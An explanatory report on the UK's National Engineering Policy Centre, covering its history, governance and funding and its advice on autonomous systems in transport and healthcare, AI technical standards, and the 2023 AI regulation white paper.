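# The UK's National Engineering Policy Centre and its advice on artificial intelligence

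## What the National Engineering Policy Centre is and how it produces advice

The National Engineering Policy Centre (NEPC, or the Centre) is a partnership of 42 UK engineering bodies that advises policymakers on behalf of the engineering profession. The Royal Academy of Engineering (the Academy), the UK's national academy for engineering, leads and hosts the partnership. The Centre began in January 2019. Its subjects include sewage in rivers, the electricity grid and artificial intelligence (AI). On AI, it has studied autonomous systems in transport and healthcare, advised on regulation and technical standards, and reported on the technology's environmental impact.

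### A profession without one voice

People in the UK can work in engineering without joining a professional body, and most do. Those who want professional registration get it through a professional engineering institution, a membership body for one branch of engineering. There are dozens of these institutions, covering fields such as civil, mechanical and chemical engineering, lighting, plumbing and railway signalling, and the profession's regulator currently licenses 39 of them, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering. In March 2016 the three largest were the Institution of Civil Engineers, the Institution of Mechanical Engineers (IMechE) and the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), which together had about 70 per cent of the country's professional engineers. That month they asked John Uff, a barrister who had trained as a civil engineer, to review how the profession organised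 itself.

*UK Engineering 2016* (Uff, 2017) collected harsh criticism of the profession, much of it from the institutions themselves. One called the profession fragmented and its leadership ill-defined. The chairman of a large consultancy complained that nobody spoke for engineering as a whole. The Academy conceded that engineers had less influence in Whitehall than their numbers and economic importance warranted. It already acted as the government's principal engineering adviser, but it had no formal link to the institutions, which regularly published their own views. In a paper annexed to the review, the civil engineers wrote that each institution gave officials good advice from its own discipline but left them to combine the reports.

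The review recommended that the Academy continue to speak for the profession and build formal links with the institutions so that it could represent them better. It did not propose the Centre. It did recommend a "joint body", but this was meant to merge the institutions' activities and eventually their memberships, a much more ambitious aim than the Centre's. Uff expected people to think this proposal the least likely to happen, and noted that the review was the fourth report to make it.

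The institutions adopted a milder plan. In April 2017, the three that had paid for the review agreed on five work streams. The Engineering Council's *Review of UK engineering profession published* (2017) lists advice to governments first. The Centre fits that work stream well because it gives officials a single point of contact without requiring any institution to merge with another or stop publishing under its own name.

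The Centre opened in January 2019 at the Royal Academy of Engineering, with the chief executive of the Civil Service and the head of the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence among the guests. In July, when the partners met in plenary, the Academy announced that the safety and ethics of autonomous systems was one of three priority projects. The partners' first joint publication, on 10 September 2019, was a manifesto of 20 actions. It had five headings, none of them specifically for AI: skills, innovation, digital, infrastructure, and energy and climate change (PWE Magazine, *Engineering profession calls for action to secure the UK’s future economy*, 2019).

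### The partners

The reported number of partners rose from 38 in July 2019 to 39 that September. An undated IET page gives 43, and the Centre now gives 42, including the Academy. The July 2019 announcement gives a total of 38 but lists 39 bodies, so some of the early change probably reflects whether the Academy counted itself.

The National Engineering Policy Centre is usually said to represent 450,000 engineers, but in its June 2024 priorities for the next Parliament it gave a figure of more than 700,000. A few extra partners can hardly account for a jump of that size, and the two figures may well cover different groups of people. The Centre "represents" these engineers only in the sense that they belong to a partner body; they have not necessarily approved what it publishes.

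Most partners have little to do with AI, but five are closely relevant to it, including BCS, the IET and IMechE. BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, is the body for computing professionals, so it comes closest among the partners to representing the people who build AI models. The IET covers electrical, electronic and control engineering, including the hardware and networks that AI runs on. IMechE's members design machines that software increasingly controls, such as vehicles, robots and medical equipment.

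The other two are small and specialised. INCOSE UK is the British chapter of the International Council on Systems Engineering. Systems engineering deals with how the parts of a complicated system, including people, behave when joined together. Members of the Safety and Reliability Society work out how a system can fail, how often, and with what result. Neither body was among the partners named in July 2019, but both are now on the National Engineering Policy Centre's published list. They gave the Centre expertise it needed for its work on autonomous systems.

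### Who runs it and who pays

The Centre appears to be legally and financially part of the Royal Academy of Engineering. *Engineering better lives*, the Academy's strategy to 2030, lists the Centre as one of five "flagship products", alongside a hub for start-up companies and a programme of research fellowships. The Centre is not one of the Academy's two subsidiaries.

A committee of the Royal Academy of Engineering oversees the Centre. According to the Academy's *Engineering Policy Centre Committee* page, the committee is responsible to the Academy's Trustee Board for engineering policy, apart from education and training. Professor Eleanor Stride chairs the committee, and its other members are sixteen Fellows, the senior engineers whom the Academy elects, and two people from outside the Fellowship. The page lists members as individuals and marks no seats for partner institutions. Fellows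 elect 12 of the 15 trustees from among themselves, according to the Academy's *Trustee Board* page.

The Academy formally has the final say, but the partners have other ways to influence the Centre's work. They spent a year together writing its first five-year strategy, which runs to 2027. The institutions' chief executives also meet four or five times a year in a separate Professional Engineering Committee, for which the Academy provides the secretariat.

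The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Annual report and accounts 2024/25* (2025) records a core government grant of £42.9 million, about 60 per cent of the group's income of £71.8 million. The Charity Commission's register entry, *The Royal Academy of Engineering*, lists seven government grants totalling £56.7 million, or 79 per cent of income. Most of this public money goes on research and innovation. The Academy spent £7.35 million on "policy and engagement" and employed an average of 55 people in policy and external affairs, out of a staff of 247. Both figures include work that is not the Centre's, such as public events and press, so they are upper limits on the money and staff the Academy gives the Centre. A restricted fund for policy on decarbonising the grid spent £450,000 in the same year, which gives a sense of what one large subject can cost.

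The core grant comes from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also consults on AI policy. The Academy describes the Centre's advice as independent, and the grant is chiefly for promoting engineering research, but the arrangement means that the Centre often advises its host's main funder.

### How a project runs

Some projects begin with a commission, others with a government consultation or the partners' own list of priorities. For a full report, the Academy convenes a working group of Fellows, members of the institutions and outside specialists. The net zero group, for instance, drew on mechanical and chemical engineers and on the British Academy, the national body for the humanities and social sciences, according to *National Engineering Policy Centre will draw on wide range of expertise* in Research Professional News. Interviews or a roundtable provide further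 evidence. Academy policy staff organise the work, draft the text and take the published report to government departments.

The report on decarbonising Britain's electricity system is the best documented case. An independent working group led by the Academy compiled it, with contributions from the IET and the Institution of Civil Engineers. The process also included a roundtable. The energy minister spoke at the report's launch in Parliament. Academy representatives then briefed the energy department's permanent secretary and chief scientific adviser, the system operator and the regulator. They also ran a workshop for the government's Clean Power Unit and reused the findings in a consultation response on data sharing.

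Consultation responses take less work to produce. The Centre's response to the 2023 white paper on AI regulation drew on its earlier reports and responses, roundtables with BCS, and comments from Fellows. The institutions can also help write the text. *Invest 2035*, from the Institution of Gas Engineers and Managers (IGEM), describes a reply to the government's industrial strategy that they helped write.

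Both processes produce mostly organised expert judgement, so the advice depends a good deal on who takes part. Its effect is also hard to measure. The Royal Academy of Engineering reports that the Centre, in its critical materials study of October 2024, asked ministers to recommit to a ban on single-use vapes, and that the government confirmed its plans later that month. The ban had already been promised, so the confirmation doesn't show that the study changed the government's plans. Much of the Academy's account of the Centre's influence consists of lists of meetings and briefings, which show that the Centre had access but not that it changed any decisions.

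### Whose name is on what

The Royal Academy of Engineering's list of publications distinguishes the Centre's work on AI from the Academy's own, and the table follows that list. The Centre and the Academy are easy to confuse because they share a website, staff and often experts. The listed dates can be later than the submission dates. For example, the evidence to the House of Lords inquiry on large language models was submitted in September 2023, before its listed date.

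| Date listed | Title | Author body |
|---|---|---|
| From 2020 | Safety and ethics of autonomous systems (several reports) | The Centre |
| March 2023 | Accelerating effective and safe adoption of artificial intelligence in the healthcare system (workshop) | Academy of Medical Sciences and the Academy |
| February 2024 | AI regulation white paper consultation response | The Centre |
| February 2024 | House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee inquiry response | The Academy |
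| February 2025 | Foundations for environmentally sustainable AI | The Centre, with the IET and BCS |
| January 2026 | AI Growth Lab call for evidence response | The Academy |
| May 2026 | Innovation in the NHS: Personalised Medicine and AI inquiry response | The Centre, for the Academy and IMechE |
| November 2026 | Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system: call for evidence response | The Academy |

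The Centre submitted the May 2026 entry on behalf of only two of the 42 bodies. The 2025 report names three bodies. The other two entries for 2026 are the Academy's alone, although the November one draws on work done through the Centre. The phrase "the engineering profession's view on AI" therefore fits some of these documents much better than others, and none of the 2026 ones particularly well.

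The Engineering Council, a separate body, regulates the profession. It holds the register of engineers and technicians and licenses the institutions to put people forward for it. Its *Our partners* page distinguishes this role from the Academy's, which is to promote excellence in engineering. Uff rejected a merger of the two bodies, arguing that a regulator has to be separate from those who promote the profession.

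In June 2025 the Engineering Council published its own report on AI, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Working Group Close-out Report and Recommendations* (2025), which it developed with the Science Council and the Society for the Environment. The working group saw AI as an opportunity but warned about ethics and about equality, diversity and inclusion. It supported appropriate use of AI in engineering education, and use by both applicants and institutions in professional registration. This advice concerns how people become engineers, whereas the Centre's AI work concerns the systems engineers build and the rules for them.

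### Basic terms

Engineers use a handful of words more strictly than the press does, and the Centre's AI work leans on them.

An *automated* system carries out set functions or advises a person, who still makes the decisions. Cruise control, for example, holds the speed that the driver chose. An *autonomous* system makes decisions and acts on them without a human operator, often in unpredictable surroundings. An example is a delivery robot that picks its own way along a pavement and stops for a child. The distinction depends on who decides, so even a very sophisticated system is automated if it only makes recommendations.

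A *deterministic* system always gives the same output for the same input. A *non-deterministic* one may not; a chatbot that picks its words partly at random is a familiar example. If a deterministic system handles an input correctly once, it will do so every time, but a non-deterministic system may pass a test once and fail it the next time. If it completes 300 independent runs without a failure, testers can conclude, at 95 per cent confidence, that its failure rate is below about 1 per cent, but a brake needs a far lower limit. A deterministic system can still make mistakes, and an image classifier of this kind that misidentifies an unfamiliar picture will misidentify it every time.

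*Verification* means checking that a system meets its specification, and *validation* means checking that the specification is right for the real use. Suppose a specification requires a vehicle to stop within 20 metres on dry tarmac. A vehicle intended for winter driving may pass every verification test and still fail validation, because the specification doesn't cover wet or icy roads.

A *safety case* is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system's hazards in a given use are known and adequately controlled. Moving the system to a new hospital or road can invalidate that argument. A *technical standard* is an agreed document of requirements or good practice. It is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a buyer requires it.

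## Studies of autonomous systems in transport and healthcare

The Centre's first large AI project was on the safety and ethics of autonomous systems. It began in 2019 under the computer scientist Nick Jennings, who chaired a working group of twelve. The group included academics who study software verification and safety, and Paul Newman, chief technical officer of Oxbotica, a developer of self-driving software. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Autonomous Systems* (2009) had already dealt with the subject's social, legal and ethical side. The Centre's project led to a general overview in 2020, studies of transport and healthcare, and a 2022 workshop on technical standards.

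### Six kinds of challenge

For the overview, the Centre consulted members of the public, engineers, policymakers and regulators. It sorted the problems they raised into six kinds, which the Royal Academy of Engineering summarised at the launch. Most of the examples here come from the project's later work on transport.

The technical challenge is to find new methods of verification and validation. BAE Systems' *Opportunities in autonomy* contrasts an airbag, which always fires when sensors detect a crash, with a self-driving car, whose designers can't define in advance every situation it will meet.

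*Professional responsibility* concerns the codes and standards that guide engineers' conduct. If a self-driving car killed someone, prosecutors would be unlikely to charge an individual engineer, because they could not show a guilty mind. Professional codes therefore matter more than they would if engineers were likely to be prosecuted.

An uncrewed vessel's 2019 voyage from the UK to Belgium, controlled from an operations centre in the UK, illustrated the *regulation* challenge. The trip needed a special agreement between the two countries. The vessel was exempt from the usual load line certificate, which concerns how deep a ship may safely sit in the water, but no alternative document existed for it to carry. Work on new certification documents followed.

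*Oversight* covers liability and who decides whether a system's benefits justify its risks. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, a self-driving car's insurer pays accident victims first. Someone must still work out whether the fault lay in a sensor, the software or how they were connected.

Public acceptance can depend on what people know. Airline passengers often do not know that a machine largely controls their flight, yet many are very uncomfortable with the idea of having no pilot.

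The *ethics* challenge includes choices that look purely technical. A car's statistically safest manoeuvre may surprise other drivers, whose reactions may cause an accident elsewhere. Programmers have to decide how far the car should follow the unwritten rules of the road. The engineers found this more useful to discuss than the trolley problem, the thought experiment about sacrificing one person to save several. The trolley problem assumes that every option is bad and that the driver can predict the results exactly.

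### Four modes of transport

The transport study grew out of a roundtable on 15 January 2020 with technical, legal and policy experts from road, rail, sea and air. The National Engineering Policy Centre published *The journey to an autonomous transport system* in December 2020. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering, seven engineering bodies made particular contributions, including BCS, the IET, IMechE and the Royal Aeronautical Society.

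| Mode | Position in 2020 | Reasons for wanting autonomy | A difficulty of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Trials in UK cities with safety drivers aboard; one 230-mile self-navigated journey | Fewer accidents; freight | Very little time to decide, among many unpredictable road users |
| Rail | No physical driver on the Docklands Light Railway since 1987; some Underground services partly automated | Lower costs, more trains on the same track | Slow changes to outsourced software |
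| Sea | Trial voyages by uncrewed and partly autonomous ships | Lower running costs; fewer people in danger | Secure communications over long distances |
| Air | Flights mostly automated under a pilot's supervision; delivery drones on trial in Singapore | Crowded cities, pilot shortages | Permission to test |

Driverless trains had been in service for more than thirty years, but on tracks that keep out most unpredictable hazards, whereas a driverless car has to predict what a cyclist will do. Long experience of automation in one mode of transport is therefore a poor guide to how soon another can operate without people.

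People working on different modes of transport also learned little from each other or from tests abroad. The Ministry of Defence reportedly tested an uncrewed aircraft, the Airbus Zephyr, in Australia because permission was hard to get in the UK. The UK then didn't recognise the results, and a second clearance process doubled the cost and effort.

The roundtable compared how long it takes to update software in self-driving cars and in rail. Car developers could change their software and install it across a test fleet in about six hours. In rail, outsourced development reportedly took eight weeks, and checking the functional safety of the result took another 17. The rail total is roughly 700 times as long, but the two figures don't measure the same thing. The cars were demonstrators with safety drivers ready to take over, while the rail figure includes the safety work for software that must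 be fit for service. The Centre attributed the difference partly to who owns the software, and advised public buyers to think carefully about ownership. Some of the 17 weeks of safety checks may be unnecessary, but the comparison can't show how many.

### Proving that a driving system is safe

Engineers have traditionally assured critical software with *formal methods*, mathematical proofs that a program behaves as designed. The National Engineering Policy Centre described two limits on these methods. Driving software runs to millions of lines and changes continually, so a proof is hard to produce and soon out of date. Some developers also use end-to-end machine learning, in which a single trained model turns sensor data into driving commands. Formal methods could not handle such software at the time, because a proof needs a precise statement of what the program should do, and nobody can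 define mathematically what every pedestrian looks like to a camera.

The Centre pointed to two newer approaches. *Safety of the intended functionality*, the subject of a 2019 international specification, deals with accidents in which no part breaks, such as when low sun blinds a working camera. *Responsibility-sensitive safety* is a mathematical model of cautious driving, with rules for safe distances, lane changes and giving way. An engineer can prove that a car which obeys the model keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, but the proof assumes that the car has detected that vehicle.

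The Centre wanted developers to test whole systems. A camera and a braking system may each pass their own tests, but the car may still stop too late because the image takes a fraction of a second too long to process. Simulation lets testers vary weather, surroundings and reflections to create scenes that no car has encountered. Real trials reveal situations nobody thought to simulate, including cases where a car behaves in ways the people around it don't expect.

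### How safe is safe enough?

The Centre's paper puts the acceptable risk on the road at 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million, on the principle that adding autonomous vehicles should not affect the death rate of a typical healthy young person. According to the paper, it is difficult to prove that the vehicles meet this standard before they are widely used.

The paper gives no unit of exposure for its figure of 10⁻⁷. It mentions micromorts, which are one-in-a-million chances of death, but does not specify the distance, time or activity over which the risk is measured. In Great Britain, about 1,600 people die on the roads each year and vehicles cover some 330 billion miles, which is about one death per 200 million miles. If 10⁻⁷ means one death per ten million miles, it would permit cars twenty times as dangerous as present traffic. If it means each person's risk over a year, it would require a risk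 more than 200 times lower than at present. Measuring the risk per hour or per journey would give different results again.

A low rate of fatal failures is difficult to prove because testing must cover so much driving without one, whatever the unit of measurement. Suppose that each unit of driving carries the same independent probability *p* of a fatal failure. The chance of completing *n* units without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below *p*, testers need this chance to be no more than 0.05, so *n* must be at least (ln 20)/*p*, or about 3/*p*. For *p* = 10⁻⁷, that is about 30 million failure-free units.

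A large company can meet this requirement if the unit is a mile, but if it is an hour, a hundred cars driving day and night would need about 34 years. A single death during testing raises the requirement to about 47 million units. Every change to the software also weakens the evidence, because a slightly different system did the earlier driving. A developer who updates the fleet in six hours may therefore never accumulate enough units.

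### The answer in law

Parliament has since set a safety standard for self-driving vehicles in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which received royal assent on 20 May 2024. The Act builds on a four-year review by the Law Commissions (the bodies that review the law in England and Wales and in Scotland). The transport secretary must authorise a self-driving vehicle before it may use the roads without a human monitoring it, and the vehicle must be capable of travelling autonomously, "safely and legally". To judge safety, the secretary must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles. Ministers must frame these principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and the roads become safer overall.

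The Department for Transport published a draft of that statement, containing ten principles, in *Automated vehicles* (June 2026). Vehicles should, for example, obey traffic law, respond to hazards proactively, behave predictably and operate only within the limits of their design. The Department expects careful and competent drivers to do better than average ones, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. It chose not to demand more than careful and competent driving, partly because nobody had defined a higher standard and partly to match a planned United Nations regulation, which would also require manufacturers to produce a safety case.

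The draft contains no numerical target. The Department explained that British trials will be too small to show with statistical significance, in the short to medium term, whether vehicles had met one. The Centre raised the same difficulty in 2020. The best evidence comes from the United States, where the robotaxi company Waymo found 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. This finding was possible because serious injuries are much more common than deaths. British traffic causes one death per 200 million miles, so Waymo would need to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show with the same confidence that its fleet kills fewer people.

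Examiners will therefore judge behaviour before authorisation, and the government will monitor results afterwards and publish a report each year. The Department reasons that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, the fleet will be as safe as those drivers. This is the weakest step in the scheme, because a test modelled on good human driving may miss mistakes that people don't usually make. At the launch of the Centre's transport paper, Newman said that autonomous systems would make far fewer mistakes than people, but probably mistakes of a different kind. The annual monitoring should eventually detect these, but only after some accidents have happened.

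The standard is also vague. Participants in public workshops gave it moderate support but often found it ambiguous. In research for the Department, Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues noted that earlier consultation had produced no clear definition.

None of this is fully in force. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament that the final statement would come before it in 2027. Full implementation should follow in the second half of that year, according to *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm CMS. Wayve and Uber have already launched a taxi service in London using autonomous cars that are still supervised, according to Wilson (2026), in *UK Automated Vehicles Bill and Autonomous Taxi*. The London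 Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) covers who should consent to driverless passenger services, as well as road danger, congestion, accessibility and drivers' jobs.

### Healthcare: software that advises

For its second study, the National Engineering Policy Centre interviewed people from industry, universities, government, regulators and charities during 2021. *Towards autonomous systems in healthcare* (2023) concluded that no system in healthcare was yet operating autonomously and making informed decisions in complex environments. Diagnostic software offered a reading, but a clinician made the decision. A surgeon at a console directed the movements of surgical robots such as Versius.

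The models were also *locked*. A developer trains a locked model and then fixes it before any hospital uses it, so in use it is deterministic and does not learn from patient data. Skin Analytics, which makes software for detecting skin cancer, updated its locked model by gathering new data, training a new version, then verifying and validating that version before release.

Locking a model makes it easier to test, but the model can become less accurate as conditions change. Models trained on patients from the first wave of COVID-19 accurately predicted who would need intensive care. By 2023 they performed poorly, because patients with the virus were very different. A model that kept learning would have adapted, but its 2020 test results would no longer have predicted its behaviour. The Centre thought self-learning systems were a distant prospect in healthcare. It still wanted regulators to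 prepare for them, with checks throughout a product's life as well as before sale.

The Centre tended to treat locking and human control as one subject, but they are better treated separately, because a locked model can make decisions that nobody checks and a model that learns continually can be limited to giving advice. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration had already authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a screening result without a clinician reading the image. That is a narrow task in a controlled setting, so the Centre's finding may still be correct as worded, but it was too strong as a general description of medicine. It has also become dated, since in 2025 Skin Analytics obtained European certification for its software to make some decisions without a clinician's check, the safeguard that the Centre had described two years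 earlier.

### Who answers for a stroke patient

One of the Centre's case studies is e-Stroke, software from the company Brainomix that uses deep learning to interpret CT scans immediately after a stroke. A clinician then chooses the treatment. A stroke may come from a clot or a bleed, and drugs that dissolve clots can make a bleed worse, so doctors need a brain scan before they treat. The patient loses brain tissue during the wait. The Centre reported that the software reads scans as well as a highly trained specialist and that more patients get the best treatment as a result, but it gave no trial or accuracy figures for either claim.

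Clinicians are currently responsible for the treatments they choose. If software made the choice, responsibility might instead fall on the developer, the hospital that bought the product or whoever was meant to supervise it. The Centre distinguished *moral responsibility* (who deserves blame) from *legal liability* (who must answer in law). It found that autonomous systems would complicate both and that legislation had not yet addressed this.

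Some of the shift happens while the software still only advises. A doctor who overrules it may appear to be at fault if the patient does badly, and the Centre warned that fear of litigation could lead doctors to agree with it even when their wider knowledge of the patient suggested otherwise. Tiredness and a busy ward also make agreement more likely. A junior doctor working at night in a hospital with no stroke specialist on duty may have little basis for disagreeing. In these situations, the software effectively makes the final decision, although it is formally the doctor's.

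The Centre recommended that systems show the assumptions and uncertainty behind their outputs, and that hospitals be clear about where responsibility passes between machine and clinician. It said regulators should refuse a product if its developer can't obtain training data that represents the patients it is for, and should reassess a model after it is retrained on a different dataset. It did not set a numerical threshold for acceptable safety, but asked for patients to be part of that discussion because they bear the largest risk.

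By 2026 the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee had opened an inquiry into why the NHS so often fails to adopt British innovations in the life sciences, with AI and personalised medicine as its examples. The Royal Academy of Engineering says the Centre's written evidence of May 2026 drew on Fellows, award holders and members of the Academy's start-up hub. Founders know the obstacles well, but they also stand to gain if the NHS buys more. The 2023 report had already described several obstacles: old computer systems, patient data scattered across many NHS bodies, a confusing path through regulation and too few clinicians confident with such software. All of these hold back even tools that only give advice, well before anyone has to decide what an autonomous tool may do.

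### The evidence, and a study that did not appear

Roundtables and interviews are good at bringing out what practitioners know but rarely publish. Examples here are the missing ship's certificate, the Zephyr's second clearance and the 25-week railway cycle, which a literature review might have overlooked. The roundtables also brought together people from different industries, which was a large part of their purpose.

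Roundtables and interviews can't show how common a problem is or whether a product works. The six-hour and 25-week figures are reports from people in the field and don't show what is typical. The Centre fairly presented its transport paper as a summary of the range of views at the roundtable, but it didn't count how many people held each view. The healthcare report doesn't state how many people the Centre interviewed. De Leeuw recounts in *Safety and Ethics of Autonomous Systems* that one participant at a half-day discussion the Centre held in London complained that technical standards are written by those who can afford to attend the meetings. The same complaint could apply to roundtables, and only one major supplier of industrial automation attended the London discussion.

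The Centre had planned to compare three very different sectors and then make recommendations that applied to all of them. In December 2020 it announced that the third study would cover social media. The Academy's list of its AI work, which runs to November 2026, contains no such study, and the Centre appears never to have published one. Social media would have been an awkward but useful case. The software that picks each user's next post does so billions of times a day without a human operator, so it already met the Centre's definition of autonomous at a time when cars still had safety drivers and doctors were still involved in using the hospital software.

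## Advice on technical standards and AI regulation

The Centre next asked whether one set of technical standards could help regulators in every industry that uses autonomous systems. On 28 April 2022 the Royal Academy of Engineering hosted a workshop for standards bodies, companies, academics and regulators, including the Health and Safety Executive and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The Academy published an account of the workshop in March 2023, the same month the government set out its plans for regulating AI. The Centre's response to those plans draws heavily on the workshop.

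### Three standards

The workshop discussed three documents from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international professional body that also writes the standards behind Wi-Fi. IEEE intends all three for any autonomous system, whether a machine or software. The letter P before a number marks a draft.

P7001 sets out measurable levels of transparency, so a buyer can specify a level before development starts and later check that the product reaches it. The levels differ by audience because an accident investigator needs a detailed record of what a machine sensed and did, while a passenger needs an explanation in plain language.

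P7009 covers fail-safe design, meaning what a system does when something goes wrong and nobody is there to take over. A delivery robot can usually stop safely, but a drone that stops its motors will fall and could hit people below. The standard offers ways to build fail-safe mechanisms and measure how well they work, but leaves each industry to decide what counts as safe enough.

P2817 is a verification guide that helps developers combine mathematical proof, simulation, statistical estimates of how likely a behaviour is, and real-world tests for the riskier scenarios. Once the system is in use, a monitor checks that it stays within its predicted limits.

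At the workshop, the chair of each IEEE working group presented that group's own standard. The published account gives no evidence that products built to these standards are safer, and such evidence was very unlikely to exist for the two standards that were still drafts.

IEEE (2022) had published the transparency standard on 4 March, eight weeks before the workshop. It remains active and is free to download. The fail-safe standard took longer. IEEE (2024) published it in July 2024, seven years after authorising the work, and approved a follow-on project that November. The verification guide is still unfinished, so regulators have had only a draft to work from in the area where they had the most trouble. Redfield, Mullins and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Autonomous Systems*, reported in June that the guide was "approaching completion" after six years.

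### The nuclear regulator's difficulty

Andrew White of the ONR explained to the workshop why verification is difficult for a regulator. The ONR asks nuclear operators for explicit evidence that a system is safe, but doesn't tell them which standards to use. For conventional software, this evidence is a safety case showing that the operator has reduced the risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the ONR expects the software to be mainly deterministic.

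Nobody can produce a safety case in that form for a non-deterministic system, because it would need evidence for every outcome. The ONR accepts that AI systems will fail, but they fail in varied and poorly understood ways. The workshop participants added that many regulators still rely on analysing predictable hazards, a method likely to be "unpredictably wrong" for any non-trivial autonomous system.

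Making an AI system deterministic would give the ONR repeatable tests, but the evidence would still be incomplete. A locked image classifier, for example, is deterministic, yet its developer can't test it on every image a camera might produce. White proposed defining an acceptable level of risk and using regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under adjusted rules) to work out with developers which questions need answering.

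The workshop ended with four calls to action:

- The Better Regulation Executive, a government unit, should work with the UK Regulators Network to get regulators in different sectors to collaborate on AI.
- Regulators need training courses on AI and its standards, and standards bodies should use consistent language.
- Standards bodies and regulators should develop usable standards on further subjects, such as security and human interaction.
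- Regulators, engineering institutions and public buyers should promote the standards to industry.

None of these had a deadline or a budget. The Centre repeated all four in its response to the white paper, which suggests little had happened in the meantime.

### The white paper and the Centre's response

The government's white paper on AI regulation, published on 29 March 2023, proposed no new regulator or law for the time being. Existing regulators would apply five principles within their own fields: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Central functions in government would monitor risks, coordinate the regulators and support innovators. Nick Jennings, who chaired the Centre's committee and its work on autonomous systems, welcomed the principles in a statement from the Royal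 Academy of Engineering and asked for investment in regulation proportionate to AI's economic value.

*Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI)*, the National Engineering Policy Centre's formal response, is undated. The Academy lists it under February 2024, but the Centre probably finished it in June 2023, because it draws on a roundtable held on 5 June and the consultation closed on 21 June. It also describes a standard published in December 2023 as due in late 2023. It therefore predates the government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and most of the political argument about advanced models.

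BCS led the roundtable on behalf of the government's Office for AI. BCS's *AI Regulation* lists 17 participants, including eight academics, two officials from the Office for AI and four members of the Centre's working group on autonomous systems. None came from a company that builds large AI models. The discussion was strongest on machinery. Robert Merrall, a consultant who works on farming, said that the safety measures on collaborative farm robots depend more on what insurers will accept than on any objective measure.

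### Labels and safety cases

The government asked whether organisations should have to say when they use AI. The Centre thought this desirable in some cases. For example, a clinician who saw a reliable watermark on text from a language model would know to read it with care. But a passenger in a self-driving car gains nothing from learning that its cameras use AI, because this doesn't show how the system might fail. The Centre also thought that people who are refused something by a computer have the same reason to know that a computer made the decision whether it used AI or a simple formula.

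Published safety cases would fill that gap. Companies have a reason to resist, because a detailed safety case can reveal how a product works. One participant in the roundtable suggested that public bodies should publish theirs first.

The Centre didn't say how much of a safety case a company could withhold. In 2026, the Academy suggested that companies in government-supervised trials publish a summary of results and give regulators a technical annex. A similar split could work for safety cases, but the public would have to trust regulators to check the part they can't see, and regulators may lack the skills to do so.

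### Duties, central functions and skills

The white paper left open the possibility of a legal duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles. The Centre doubted that a duty would change much. It thought regulators wanted guidance so badly that they would probably adopt the principles anyway, and that they couldn't apply them without guidance for their own sectors. The evidence for this was thin, since it came from one Fellow's conversations with regulators, especially the Health and Safety Executive. Elsewhere in its response, the Centre said that a duty could strengthen the principles. It seems to have thought the duty worthwhile but much less urgent than the guidance.

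The Centre thought the central functions would help, but each regulator would still have to decide which risks to accept in its own field and what evidence to ask for. Regulators often lacked the staff for this because they competed with industry for the same few specialists. The Centre also wanted government to explore accreditation for people who develop and use AI, since easier tools were letting less experienced developers into the field.

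The Centre objected to how people were using the phrase "AI safety", arguing that it should cover physical injury and death as well as online harms. This is a natural concern for engineers whose examples are ships, trains and cars. It is also a fair one, because a regulator that focuses mainly on harmful content may not ask for a safety case.

### A model and the system around it

The response usefully distinguishes an AI model from an *AI-enabled system*, which includes the model, its interface, the conditions in which people use it and, often, a human decision-maker. A system can be bad even if its model is good. For example, a doctor may choose the wrong treatment if a hospital screen displays an accurate prediction confusingly.

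The Centre gives mean squared error as an example of a measure for models. It is the average of the squared differences between a model's predictions and the true values. Suppose two models each estimate the distance to a pedestrian 100 times. Model A is wrong by one metre every time, so its mean squared error is 1. Model B is exactly right 99 times and wrong by nine metres once, so its mean squared error is 81/100, or 0.81. Model B scores better, but its one large error may cause a car to hit the pedestrian. A car that uses model A can allow for the error by keeping an extra metre away.

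The Centre wanted regulators to judge self-driving cars by accidents and the number of people killed or seriously injured, with an analysis of the AI's part in causing them. This is the right measure, but such events are too rare to show much until a vehicle is in wide use. Regulators need other evidence until then, and the Centre looked to technical standards for some of it.

### How much weight can standards bear?

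The Centre recommended the three IEEE documents and two from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, one on managing AI within an organisation and one on managing its risks. In the same response, it cautioned that established companies tend to set standards because they can afford to attend the meetings, as a participant in the London discussion had complained. It added that some users of any standard will try to manipulate it, and that relying too much on codes written by industry could put users at risk.

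It proposed that standards bodies work together globally, with the UK taking an active part. That would reduce the number of conflicting standards, but it wouldn't help small companies or patients' groups that can't afford to attend committees, and international committees are likely to cost more to attend than national ones. The transparency standard is free to read, but free access doesn't give outsiders a say in what goes into it.

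The management standard covers how an organisation runs its AI work, so a company could meet it and still sell a dangerous product. P2817 concentrates on a system's functions and decisions rather than their outcomes, which the Centre wanted regulators to judge. Ibrahim Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, told the roundtable that a certificate doesn't always mean competence.

Some sectors also accept only ISO standards, which excludes those from the IEEE. The workshop's best suggestion was that public buyers write standards into their contracts, which would give suppliers a reason to comply even where no regulator requires it. On the Centre's evidence, standards are a good source of methods and vocabulary for a safety case, but they don't adequately replace a regulator with the power to reject one.

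### What government did

The government replied to the consultation in February 2024. The table sets the Centre's main points beside what happened.

| The Centre's view in 2023 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI is desirable but insufficient | No general duty to label; government departments must publish records of important algorithmic tools, under a standard first issued in 2021 |
| Safety cases should be public, with public bodies leading | No general requirement |
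| A statutory duty on regulators may change little without guidance | No duty; initial guidance for regulators in February 2024 |
| Central functions will help but not suffice | A central team in the science department |
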